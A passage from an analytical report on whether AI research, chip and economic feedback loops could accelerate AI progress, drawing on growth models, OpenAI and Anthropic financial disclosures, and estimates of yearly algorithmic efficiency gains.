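"Output" can also mean a country's gross domestic product (GDP) or a single company's revenue, and revenue may respond much more strongly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest it could also mean the total budget a company can raise from customers and investors. Their own estimate that today's feedback is below the threshold uses none of these definitions, because they leave out the economic loops for simplicity and because larger loops run more slowly. The estimate therefore does not rule out acceleration from both loops combined.

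### Software, chips and everything else

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, analyze the general case, in which several kinds of research speed one another up and the economy pays for all of them. Better software lets more AI researchers work on chips, better chips let more of them work on software, and both raise the economic output that pays for more hardware. To test whether growth is explosive, they put the strength of every such link in a matrix and check whether its dominant eigenvalue, a single number that measures how strongly the whole network amplifies its own growth, is above 1.

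The calibration depends mainly on β, which is 1 for software research, 0.2 for hardware research and 3.1 for research in the rest of the economy. Each doubling of research effort therefore supports about five doublings of chip performance, but only about a third of a doubling in the rest of the economy. The calibration also assumes that labour earns 60% of income.

If AI takes over the same share of human tasks everywhere, the condition for explosive growth comes down to this:

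share of tasks automated × (1/1 + 1/0.2 + 1 + 1/(0.6 × 3.1)) > 1

The first two terms in the brackets represent software and hardware research. The 1 on its own represents the economic loop in its simplest form, where AI workers produce output that pays for more AI workers. The last term represents general technology, and the 0.6 in it is the reinvestment effect that turned 1% into 1.7% above. The terms add up to 7.54, so the threshold is 1 ÷ 7.54, or 13%. Leaving out terms gives the thresholds for narrower kinds of automation.

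| Where AI takes over tasks | Sum of the terms | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware research only | 5 | 20% |
| Hardware and software research | 6 | 17% |
| All research and the production of goods | 7.54 | 13% |

These thresholds are surprisingly low, almost entirely because of chip research. Automating software research alone would only just reach the threshold at 100% automation. Automating only the production of goods and general research would require 65%. If AI helped everywhere except in chip research, the threshold would be 39%. The 13% figure therefore depends on the assumption that chip research will keep yielding five doublings for one.

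Just above a threshold, the growth rate rises very slowly, so crossing one does not mean that anything dramatic happens soon. The arithmetic also assumes that the automated share is a fixed share of the value of the work, which the economists dispute in their reply below.

Davidson and colleagues also run a simulation, which they call simple and calibrate to trends in AI progress. In it, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and growth reaches a singularity within six years. The small share in other sectors matters because software alone contributes 1 to the formula, which is exactly the threshold. The 5% adds 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 through hardware and 0.08 through the rest of the economy, for a total of 1.33.

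The result holds even under fairly pessimistic assumptions about software. With β at 1.3, the value at which the research loop faded in the earlier worked example, software contributes 0.77 and the total is still 1.10. If β for hardware were also 1 instead of 0.2, the total would fall to 0.90 and there would be no explosion. The six-year figure is therefore best read as an illustration of how a little automation outside software can push a research loop over a threshold it is already close to, and is a much weaker guide to when that might happen.

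### AI that designs chips and robots that make them

Hardware matters this much in the model because the computing power of chips has historically grown much faster than investment in them. According to 80,000 Hours, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose a million-fold. That is about 20 doublings of computing power for 4 doublings of investment, or roughly five for each doubling of investment.

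Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two ways AI could feed back into hardware. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines TSMC uses. The same number of factories then produces better chips, which run more capable AI, which designs even better chips. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the chip factories, and the extra chips train AI that designs better robots.

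Forethought gives a rough probability that each loop by itself could sustain acceleration once AI has taken over all the relevant work.

| Loop | Main delay | Probability that it accelerates by itself | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months, to train a new model | about 50% | 12 factors of ten |
| Chip technology | Many months, to refit factories and make new chips | about 65% | 6 factors of ten |
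| Chip production | Years, to build factories | about 80% | 5 factors of ten, using energy captured on Earth |

The 65% estimate starts from returns of 5, the historical figure for all inputs to hardware research. Forethought lowers this to 3 because AI would replace only the thinking, not the laboratory equipment. It then doubles the result, since better chips make the AI researchers smarter as well as more numerous, and cuts it to about 4 because the easy gains are made first. Finally, it makes an unquantified reduction because some experts believe the current way of making chips is close to its limits. Each step is a judgement, but the starting figure is so high that returns would still exceed 1 even if most of the steps were wrong. A better reason for doubt is that, as 80,000 Hours notes, the million-fold gain came partly from economies of scale as well as from innovation. An industry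 with the same researchers but without growing sales might have made less progress.

The reasoning behind the 80% is closer to that for the machine economy in the first table of this section. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which gives returns of 1, and any improvement in robot technology raises the returns further. Scarcer raw materials could lower them, though Forethought argues that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. The estimate assumes that robots can do every job in the supply chain, which is an equally demanding premise.

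Forethought adds the loops' returns together, so combining loops raises the chance of acceleration. It estimates that chance at about 75% for software and chip technology together and about 90% for all three loops. If the uncertainties were independent, the chance that at least one of the three could drive acceleration alone would be 96.5%. Forethought's figure is lower because the loops could fail for the same reason. For instance, extra intelligence might turn out to help research very little, which would weaken all of them.

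These figures set aside regulation, conflict and every other human obstacle, so they are not probabilities that an explosion will happen. Forethought says the likelihood, all things considered, is lower. Forethought also bases its discussion on mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, who wrote the Davidson paper with two others, so the figures are not independent support for that paper's model.

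The order of events may matter more than the percentages. Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can observe their own staff doing it. Chip research would come later because it depends more on physical experiments and on knowledge that specialists pass on in person, and robots would come last. If the software loop proves too weak to accelerate alone, progress could continue at roughly the 2020 to 2024 pace while the slower loops start up, then accelerate years later. An initial lack of acceleration would therefore be poor evidence that the danger or promise of faster progress had passed.

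### The economists' reply

Few economists dispute that full automation could produce explosive growth in a model, but many doubt that partial automation would raise growth very much.

In 1967 William Baumol observed that industries with fast-rising productivity, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Their products become so cheap that people spend a smaller share of their income on them and a larger share on the products of slow-improving industries. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Aghion and colleagues apply it to AI and conclude that growth depends on whatever is essential and hard to improve, even if everything else improves quickly.

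In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. The automated share of tasks approaches 100%, yet growth stays steady and workers receive about two-thirds of all income, because the few tasks that only people can do become so valuable. The same can happen within research, where it can prevent an explosion.

Everything here turns on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily more of one task makes up for less of another. If it is below 1, every task is essential, and infinite amounts of some leave total output finite. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks "weak links" and calculate what the economy would gain if machines became infinitely productive at some of them. If those tasks make up a share s of output and the elasticity is σ (sigma), output rises by a factor of

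(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of American output, and they take the cognitive work that AI might do to be about a third.

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from infinitely productive software | Gain from infinitely productive cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3. At an elasticity of 1 the gain would be infinite, since no task would be essential. Aghion and colleagues show that growth can then explode with only half the tasks in production and half of those in research automated, if new ideas build strongly enough on old ones. The low thresholds of 13% to 20% depend on the same assumption, that AI's share of the value of the work stays constant as AI becomes abundant. With weak links that share shrinks, which weakens the loop.

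That is a serious objection to any forecast that assumes a fixed list of automated tasks, but it has less force if the list keeps growing. Past growth came mostly from automating more tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of the productivity growth they achieved by 2023, even if machines had improved just as fast.

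They simulate a future economy in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. In one version, machines improve at the pace typical of American business since 1950, and economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. The other version assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Even in this version, most of the gain comes late, when the last weak links are automated. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, also argues that growth won't speed up until the vast majority of weak links are gone, because however fast a computer inverts a matrix, someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

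These numbers are less certain than the reasoning behind them. Jones and Tonetti call the paper preliminary, and they asked ChatGPT to estimate how quickly tasks were automated in the past, a method they describe as "heroic". If the true rate was half ChatGPT's estimate, then for American business as a whole, their lower bound on how much faster machines have improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

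Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough, which is consistent with Jones and Tonetti's model. Both papers also use a β of about 3 for the difficulty of general research. They disagree about how quickly the remaining human tasks will disappear, and history offers little evidence on this because no earlier machine had a general ability to learn new jobs. The blogger Bayesian Investor, responding in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly from expecting automation to come sooner. The fastest scenario in the version of Jones and Tonetti's paper discussed there has growth of 13%. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously each takes such bottlenecks.

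A gain that is small for an economy can also be very large for an AI company. A 2% gain in American output is worth roughly $600 billion a year. If AI companies captured even part of that, they could buy a great many chips while the change in GDP was barely noticeable. Cunningham and colleagues therefore argue that the economic loop could accelerate AI progress without substantial effects on the wider economy.

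It could not do so indefinitely. If an industry's revenue starts at 0.1% of an economy's output and triples every year while the economy does not grow, it reaches 8% of output after four years and 73% after six. Well before then, the industry's customers would have to become much richer for its sales to keep growing at that rate, and the weak links in the rest of the economy would limit how many chips the industry could afford.

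## What company accounts show about revenue, investment and compute

Growth models do not establish how strong the economic loop is in practice. Company accounts provide some of the evidence, because they record what customers pay for AI and what companies pay for compute.

### Which comes first, compute or revenue?

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI provides the clearest data on compute growth. Friar reports the company's annual recurring revenue and its data center capacity in gigawatts, a unit of electric power that roughly indicates compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts that capacity into an equivalent number of H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI.

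| End of year | Capacity | H100 equivalents | Annual recurring revenue | Revenue per gigawatt | Revenue per H100 equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | 100,000 | $2 billion | $10 billion | $20,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | 400,000 | $6 billion | $10 billion | $15,000 |
| 2025 | about 1.9 gigawatts | 1.7 million | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion | about $12,000 |

Annual recurring revenue is a kind of run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. For a company growing as fast as OpenAI, it is much higher than what customers paid during the year. OpenAI's revenue for all of 2025 was $13.07 billion.

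Revenue per gigawatt barely changed, which is what a company would see if it resold compute at a fixed price. Revenue per unit of computing power fell by about 40%, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. 80,000 Hours argues that doubling compute could more than double revenue, since the models also get better. That effect is not visible in these three years, but price cuts, a growing number of free users, or a shift of chips from customers to research could be hiding it.

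There is good evidence for the compute shortage that Friar describes. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even record capital spending was not buying enough compute to meet demand. By May, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year. A company that cannot serve everyone who wants to pay would earn more if it had more chips.

But a shortage also means that demand came first, and Anthropic's accounts for 2026 illustrate this better than OpenAI's. Anthropic had to disclose its finances when it applied to sell shares to the public, and it updated the disclosure on 2 and 10 November. The table's second- and third-quarter figures come from several outlets' reports of the amended filing. The first-quarter figures are the nine-month totals minus those two quarters.

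| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72% | −$1.7 billion |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | $5.5 billion | 48% | +$1.0 billion |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% | −$0.6 billion |

Between the first and second quarters, Anthropic's revenue rose 2.4-fold while its spending on compute rose only 1.6-fold. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) suggests that the revenue surge began when coding agents crossed a threshold of usefulness, around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. In the third quarter, compute spending grew faster than revenue, rising 78% while revenue rose 47%. A better model brought in customers, and the company then rushed to get chips to serve them. Extra compute may still have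 helped at the start, since Anthropic could have moved chips from research to serving customers without spending more.

The gap between revenue growth and growth in compute spending is larger over a full year. 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic更新招股书*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives figures that imply Anthropic's revenue grew 13-fold between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, while its compute spending grew 4.3-fold. Each dollar of compute therefore brought in about three times as much revenue as a year earlier, so the ratio of revenue to compute is not always as steady as OpenAI's $10 billion per gigawatt.

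### How fast revenue and spending are growing

Anthropic reported run-rate revenue of about $81 billion at the end of October. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, explains that the company multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and a month of subscription fees by 12. One strong month therefore raises the whole figure. Multiplying the third quarter's revenue by four instead would give about $68 billion.

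Growth had slowed by then (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), and Anthropic told investors to expect it to slow further, possibly sharply. Even so, revenue growing 47% every quarter would be 4.6 times as large after a year.

Part of Anthropic's growth came from overtaking OpenAI, so You and Bye add the two companies' revenue together. The combined annual run rate tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Spending on compute has grown at a similar pace. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending at $433 million in 2023 and at an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's compute spending has roughly tripled every year, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would reach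 $50 billion in 2026.

Revenue can rise because models get better, which You and Bye call progress, or because more people take up existing models, which they call diffusion. They think both have mattered, but only progress depends on the loop continuing. If models stopped improving, revenue would almost certainly keep rising for a while as firms learned to use the ones they had. One year of fast sales growth is therefore weaker evidence for the loop than it seems, although several such years in a row would be hard to explain by the spread of a single generation of products.

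### Money earned and money raised

In 2025, revenue from customers covered less than half of what OpenAI and Anthropic each spent. The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for that year public, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13.07 billion, so customers covered 38 cents of each dollar it spent. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion and had revenue of $4.5 billion, or 46 cents for each dollar spent. Some of these costs were not cash, such as shares given to staff, but investors still had to cover most of the shortfall.

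This changed at Anthropic in 2026. In the first nine months of the year, the company took in $33.2 billion and made an operating loss of $1.26 billion, so revenue covered about 96% of its operating costs, including compute.

Anthropic reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the third quarter, but $21.9 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge. The company had raised money through instruments that convert into shares, and accounting rules count changes in their estimated value as gains or losses. The $567 million operating loss also included about $2 billion in non-cash expenses for matching charitable donations.

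Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, about half of its compute bill, because it had ordered too little capacity in advance. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) identifies this spending as the cause of the swing from profit to loss. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) adds that the short-term capacity cost significantly more than similar capacity under multi-year contracts.

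EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic has purchase and lease commitments of $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing capacity and the infrastructure around it. About $70.7 billion is due within twelve months, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Almost all of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

After the first year, Anthropic's commitments up to 2030 average about $117 billion a year. If compute stayed at 58% of revenue, the company would need about $200 billion of revenue a year to cover them, roughly two and a half times its October run rate. At its recent growth rate, it would reach that level within a year. If revenue instead stayed at the October rate, the commitments would exceed it.

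Many of the contracts leave Anthropic little room for error, and some require it to pay even for capacity it doesn't use. Its customers, however, mostly pay only for what they use, and much of its revenue isn't covered by long-term contracts, as Rubio-Licht (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*.

About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in commitments that Anthropic listed on 2 November depended on conditions, such as a partner finding finance, a site being ready, or a regulator giving approval. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), the total excluded another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments. The share sale that Anthropic proposed in November would have raised up to $64.4 billion, less than one year of commitments.

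### Borrowing against future revenue

A typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that price, if OpenAI tripled its 1.9 gigawatts again, the new capacity would cost about $144 billion to build, seven times its run-rate revenue at the end of 2025.

AI companies mostly avoid this bill by renting, so someone else has to borrow the money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt to projects that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its run-rate revenue was under $9 billion.

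About $34.5 billion of this pays for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. A company created for the purpose borrows from investors, buys the equipment, leases it to Anthropic for five years, and uses the lease payments to repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can claim the equipment, and Broadcom, which profits from TPU sales, covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centers, and Google guarantees part of the rent.

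The interest rates suggest how much lenders trust Anthropic on its own. Most of the debt with Broadcom's support pays 5.75%, while the $4.5 billion without it pays 8.5%. On the $24 billion at the lower rate, the difference comes to $660 million a year. Broadcom's support explains only part of that difference, because the lenders at 5.75% also get repaid first.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. I put more weight on its condition that established suppliers be willing to share the risk.

 

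Lenders agreed to these terms early in 2026, when valuations were rising. But 吕 reports that by November OpenAI had cut the target for its next funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and that investors were discussing a value of about $1.5 trillion for Anthropic, down from about $2 trillion.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Much of the remaining money comes from the large technology companies that own the data centers. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (*Fortune*, October 2026) gives 2026 spending plans totaling as much as $740 billion for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. For years, their older businesses easily paid for such investment. In June, Epoch AI found that capital spending at these four companies and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the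 AI build-out* (*The Next Web*, October 2026) reports that Alphabet and Meta already had negative free cash flow, meaning they invested more cash than their operations produced.

Some of these companies also own part of the AI companies that rent from them. In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic, with an option for up to $20 billion more. In the same deal, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's computing capacity over ten years (Axios, *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership*, 2026). Similarly, Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI and received close to half of the $34 billion OpenAI spent in 2025.

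Money can therefore return to the company that invested it. Amazon buys shares in Anthropic, Anthropic pays Amazon for compute, and Amazon reports higher cloud sales. Ehsan points out that this makes it hard to tell how much demand for cloud computing would exist without the investment.

Circular funding explains only part of the spending, though. Even if Amazon invested the full $25 billion, that would cover at most a quarter of what Anthropic has promised to pay it. The rest has to come from customers or other investors, and Anthropic's customers paid $17 billion in the third quarter alone. The more serious problem is that if Anthropic's sales disappointed, Amazon would lose a large customer and part of the value of its Anthropic shares at the same time.

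### How companies divide their compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on running models for users. The estimates for three other companies come from Epoch AI's study of company spending in 2025. The last column comes from Denain and Wu (2026), *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

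| | Research and development | Serving customers | Final training runs, as a share of research and development |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 74% | 26% | 9.6% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 40% | no estimate |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 79% | 21% | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 95% | 5% | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese companies that published detailed accounts when they sold shares in January 2026. The last column covers slightly different periods for them.

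Denain and Wu estimate the cost of a final training run, the one that produces a released model, from the number of calculations, the speed of the chips, the share of that speed the run achieves, and the rental price. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model of the period, Epoch AI instead used the size of the computer cluster and the length of the run. For example, if 70,000 H100s ran for 125 days at $2 an hour each, the run would cost $420 million. All of OpenAI's final runs together cost roughly $500 million.

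The other $4.5 billion paid for trial runs, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Most of the research money in the economic loop pays for finding better methods, and much less pays for using them at full scale. The size of a company's largest training run is therefore a poor guide to its research effort. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI observes that companies kept building data centers while the growth of training runs slowed.

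These figures are in dollars. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during research, while staff fix a failed job or wait for a result. The OpenAI estimate is also based on documents that investors saw in September 2024, before the year was over, and it leaves out the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products.

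Rising demand can reduce the compute available for research even while total compute grows. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 60 for research and 40 for customers. Over the next six months its capacity grows by 30%, but customer demand doubles. If the company meets all of that demand, it uses 80 of its 130 units for customers and has 50 left for research, a sixth less than before. It can avoid this by raising prices, limiting usage, or renting expensive chips at short notice, as Anthropic did.

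Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Agents widen this gap because they use more compute than chats do, though serving models more efficiently helps narrow it. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

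### The delays between revenue and compute

Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, said that ordering compute far in advance is very difficult because small changes in monthly growth compound, making the range of possible outcomes very wide one or two years ahead (24/7 Wall St., 2026). Revenue that grows by 10% a month is 9.8 times as large after two years, while revenue that grows by 7% a month is 5.1 times as large. A company that ordered chips for 10% growth but grew by 7% would have nearly twice the compute its revenue could support.

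Installing chips takes weeks or months after delivery. Manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation took one quarter, and about 12 million if it took two.

Buildings take longer because a site needs permits, a large power connection and construction crews. The Information notes that such projects can take years to finance and build. Anthropic's TPU deal shows roughly how long equipment alone takes. The chips arrive in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, and lenders expect to have paid out about $24 billion by the summer of 2027, a year and a half after Anthropic announced its plans.

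So a single company can turn revenue into compute faster than the industry as a whole can. A company can rent spare chips within weeks if it pays enough, and Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data center from its competitor xAI. These deals move existing compute from one company to another. Higher revenue increases the industry's total compute only after someone has made more chips and built data centers to house them.

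### What could stop spending from growing

Memory is the tightest physical limit in these records. AI chips need a fast, expensive kind called high-bandwidth memory, whose share of their component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% two years later. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies this memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor, as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025, rather than the processors themselves.

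Electricity is another limit. Anthropic plans to use data centers with their own gas-fired power, and EconoTimes reports that the company pays for the fuel and has warned investors about pipelines. Local opposition can also delay a site, because residents often object to the noise, the water use or the effect on electricity prices.

People in the industry disagree about whether money or materials will run short first. The Information describes capital as the primary bottleneck in its introduction to a panel of executives. Their companies rent out AI chips and have to borrow heavily to buy them. The software engineer Alderson thinks most delays that look like investors losing confidence come from shortages of power, memory, chips and construction workers. The two limits are linked, because scarce memory makes every data center more expensive to finance.

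The leading companies have so far avoided part of this by taking a larger share of the world's compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of it at the end of 2025. In an illustration from Epoch AI, their share starts at 20% and their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the whole industry's, and forecasts that assume otherwise would overestimate their growth.

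The size of the economy limits how much the whole industry can speed up. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3% of US GDP. If the economy did not grow, five doublings would raise that share to 96%, and three triplings to 81%. The table shows more exactly how long such increases would take, under the same assumption. Its first column uses the recent growth rate of capital spending at the large cloud companies.

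| AI capital spending | Growing 70% a year | Doubling every year | Tripling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches 10% of US GDP | 2.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |
| Equals US GDP | 6.6 years | 5.1 years | 3.2 years |

Ordinary economic growth hardly changes this. If US GDP grew by 5% a year, spending could double annually for 5.4 years instead of 5.1. US GDP is only a reference point because the spending is worldwide, but the world economy is nearly four times as large, which would allow at most two more doublings. The first row is closer to a real limit, because no country would put its entire output into data centers. Either spending growth slows within a few years, or AI makes the economy grow far faster than it ever has.

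Compute would still grow if spending slowed, but no longer at the fourfold annual rate behind recent models. A company that spends the same amount on chips every year adds to its stock until the old ones wear out, and each dollar has bought about 30% more computing power every year.

### What accounts cannot show

Accounts record compute spending in dollars, and the price of compute changes, so spending and computing power can grow at different rates. When Anthropic's compute bill rose 78% in a quarter, part of the increase paid for expensive short-term contracts, so its computing power grew by less than 78%. In most years, spending growth understates the growth in computing power, because chips improve and the same money buys more.

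Ordinary accounts also don't show what the chips were used for. A bill for research compute could cover a training run, many small experiments, or coding agents used by the company's own staff. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to follow how companies allocate compute and how much of the research AI does. Regular figures from several companies would show whether serving customers was taking compute away from research. Outsiders can now only estimate this, often a year late.

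Anthropic's filing shows that a popular model brought in revenue and that the company then bought more compute. The largest gap is that it cannot show how much the added compute will improve the next model, or how much of the improvement would have come from better methods on the company's existing chips.

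## What statistical studies attribute to compute and to better methods

A new model usually combines more training compute with better methods, so researchers cannot tell from its test scores alone how much each contributed. In statistical studies, they estimate how much the extra compute would have improved the model by itself and attribute the rest of the improvement to better methods. Most published figures for algorithmic progress are calculated this way.

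### Measuring progress by subtraction

Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses invented numbers to show how an AI company could estimate the effect of better methods from its own records. In 2025 the company trains a model with 10^25 calculations. It knows how much better its 2025 methods would do with more compute. In 2026 it trains a model with new methods and 3 × 10^25 calculations. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 calculations to do equally well, the new methods have cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.3.

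Outsiders rely on benchmark scores and public estimates of training compute, and any error in these carries over into the gain they attribute to methods. Suppose a model improves as much as a 30-fold increase in effective compute would explain. If outsiders believe that training compute grew fivefold, they credit methods with a sixfold gain. If training compute only doubled, the gain from methods was actually 15-fold. Cunningham and colleagues warn that compute estimates are uncertain for models since 2024, the period that matters most for the research loop.

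The remainder also includes gains from better data. A company might pay experts to write thousands of practice problems, and a study that tracks only compute would attribute the resulting gain to a better algorithm. But the money for those experts came from customers or investors, so part of what looks like the research loop may be the economic loop. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what companies spend on data. A model can also learn from an earlier model's answers, in which case some of its apparent efficiency comes from compute that another company has already paid for.

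The online comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* reports that Gopher, a language model from 2021, matched two families of models from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, using roughly a tenth of their compute. The published description of Gopher contains no algorithm that obviously explains the result. A study that compared only these models on this test would conclude that methods had become ten times less efficient in two years. An AI model wrote most of the comment, so the tenfold figure deserves caution.

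### Estimates of the yearly rate

The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. It covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell by two-thirds each year from 2012 to 2023.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses benchmark scores instead. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so no single one can cover a long period. The paper's statistical model puts the ability of every AI model and the difficulty of every benchmark on one scale. Two AI models tested on different benchmarks can then be compared through other models tested on both benchmarks. Epoch AI combined this scale with estimates of the training compute of leading models and found that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a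 year.

In an essay for Epoch AI in February 2026, Ho put the rate at about ten for the whole training process, including the stages after pretraining. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists the rate of progress in those later stages as a big open problem. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated a much lower rate of 3.5 for the whole process. Cunningham and colleagues cite both figures.

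The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. The analysis fits a line through models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some level of capability with less compute than any earlier model.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
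| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | The whole training process | 3.5-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Leading models on a combined benchmark scale | about 6-fold |
| Ho, 2026 | The whole training process | about 10-fold |
| MIRI | The cheapest models to reach each level, 2023 to 2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold |

The studies measure different things, so the rise from 3 to 10 is not evidence that progress has sped up. MIRI's figure is especially hard to compare with the others. If the first company to reach a capability level used inefficient methods and a huge amount of compute, as many people believe of Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, the next company to reach it looks extraordinarily efficient. Catching up is also easier than leading, since a follower can copy methods and train on other models' answers. The rate of progress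 at the frontier is the relevant one for the research loop.

The share of AI progress that comes from methods depends on which of these rates is used. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, methods account for 42% of the growth in effective compute with a threefold gain from methods each year, 54% with a sixfold gain and 60% with a tenfold gain. These percentages compare logarithms because the gains from compute and methods multiply. The blog post *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of perhaps 60% or 80% for the share from methods.

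### Why the rate matters for the research loop

In Karthik Tadepalli's simulations for GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty about whether AI progress could keep accelerating with fixed compute and human labour. It accounts for 45% of that uncertainty.

The rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues is similarly sensitive to it. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which gives returns to research effort of 1. They then calculate that, for acceleration to sustain itself, AI research must become 15% more productive with each point models gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. They estimate from engineers' reported gains that each point has recently added about 9%, so they judge the loop too weak to sustain itself.

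Putting the other estimates into the same calculation changes the result.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Returns to research effort | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 6-fold | 1.63 | 9% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

The loop would be almost exactly at the threshold if the rate were 6, while at 10 AI progress would already be sustaining its own acceleration.

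That conclusion would be premature, because the table assumes that research effort only triples each year. Cunningham and colleagues note that research effort has probably grown faster since coding agents arrived. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference rose 100-fold in six months. If research effort also grew tenfold a year, the returns would fall back to 1 and the threshold to 15%. A useful estimate needs both growth rates from the same company over the same period, and no company has published them.

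### Anthropic's account of its own progress

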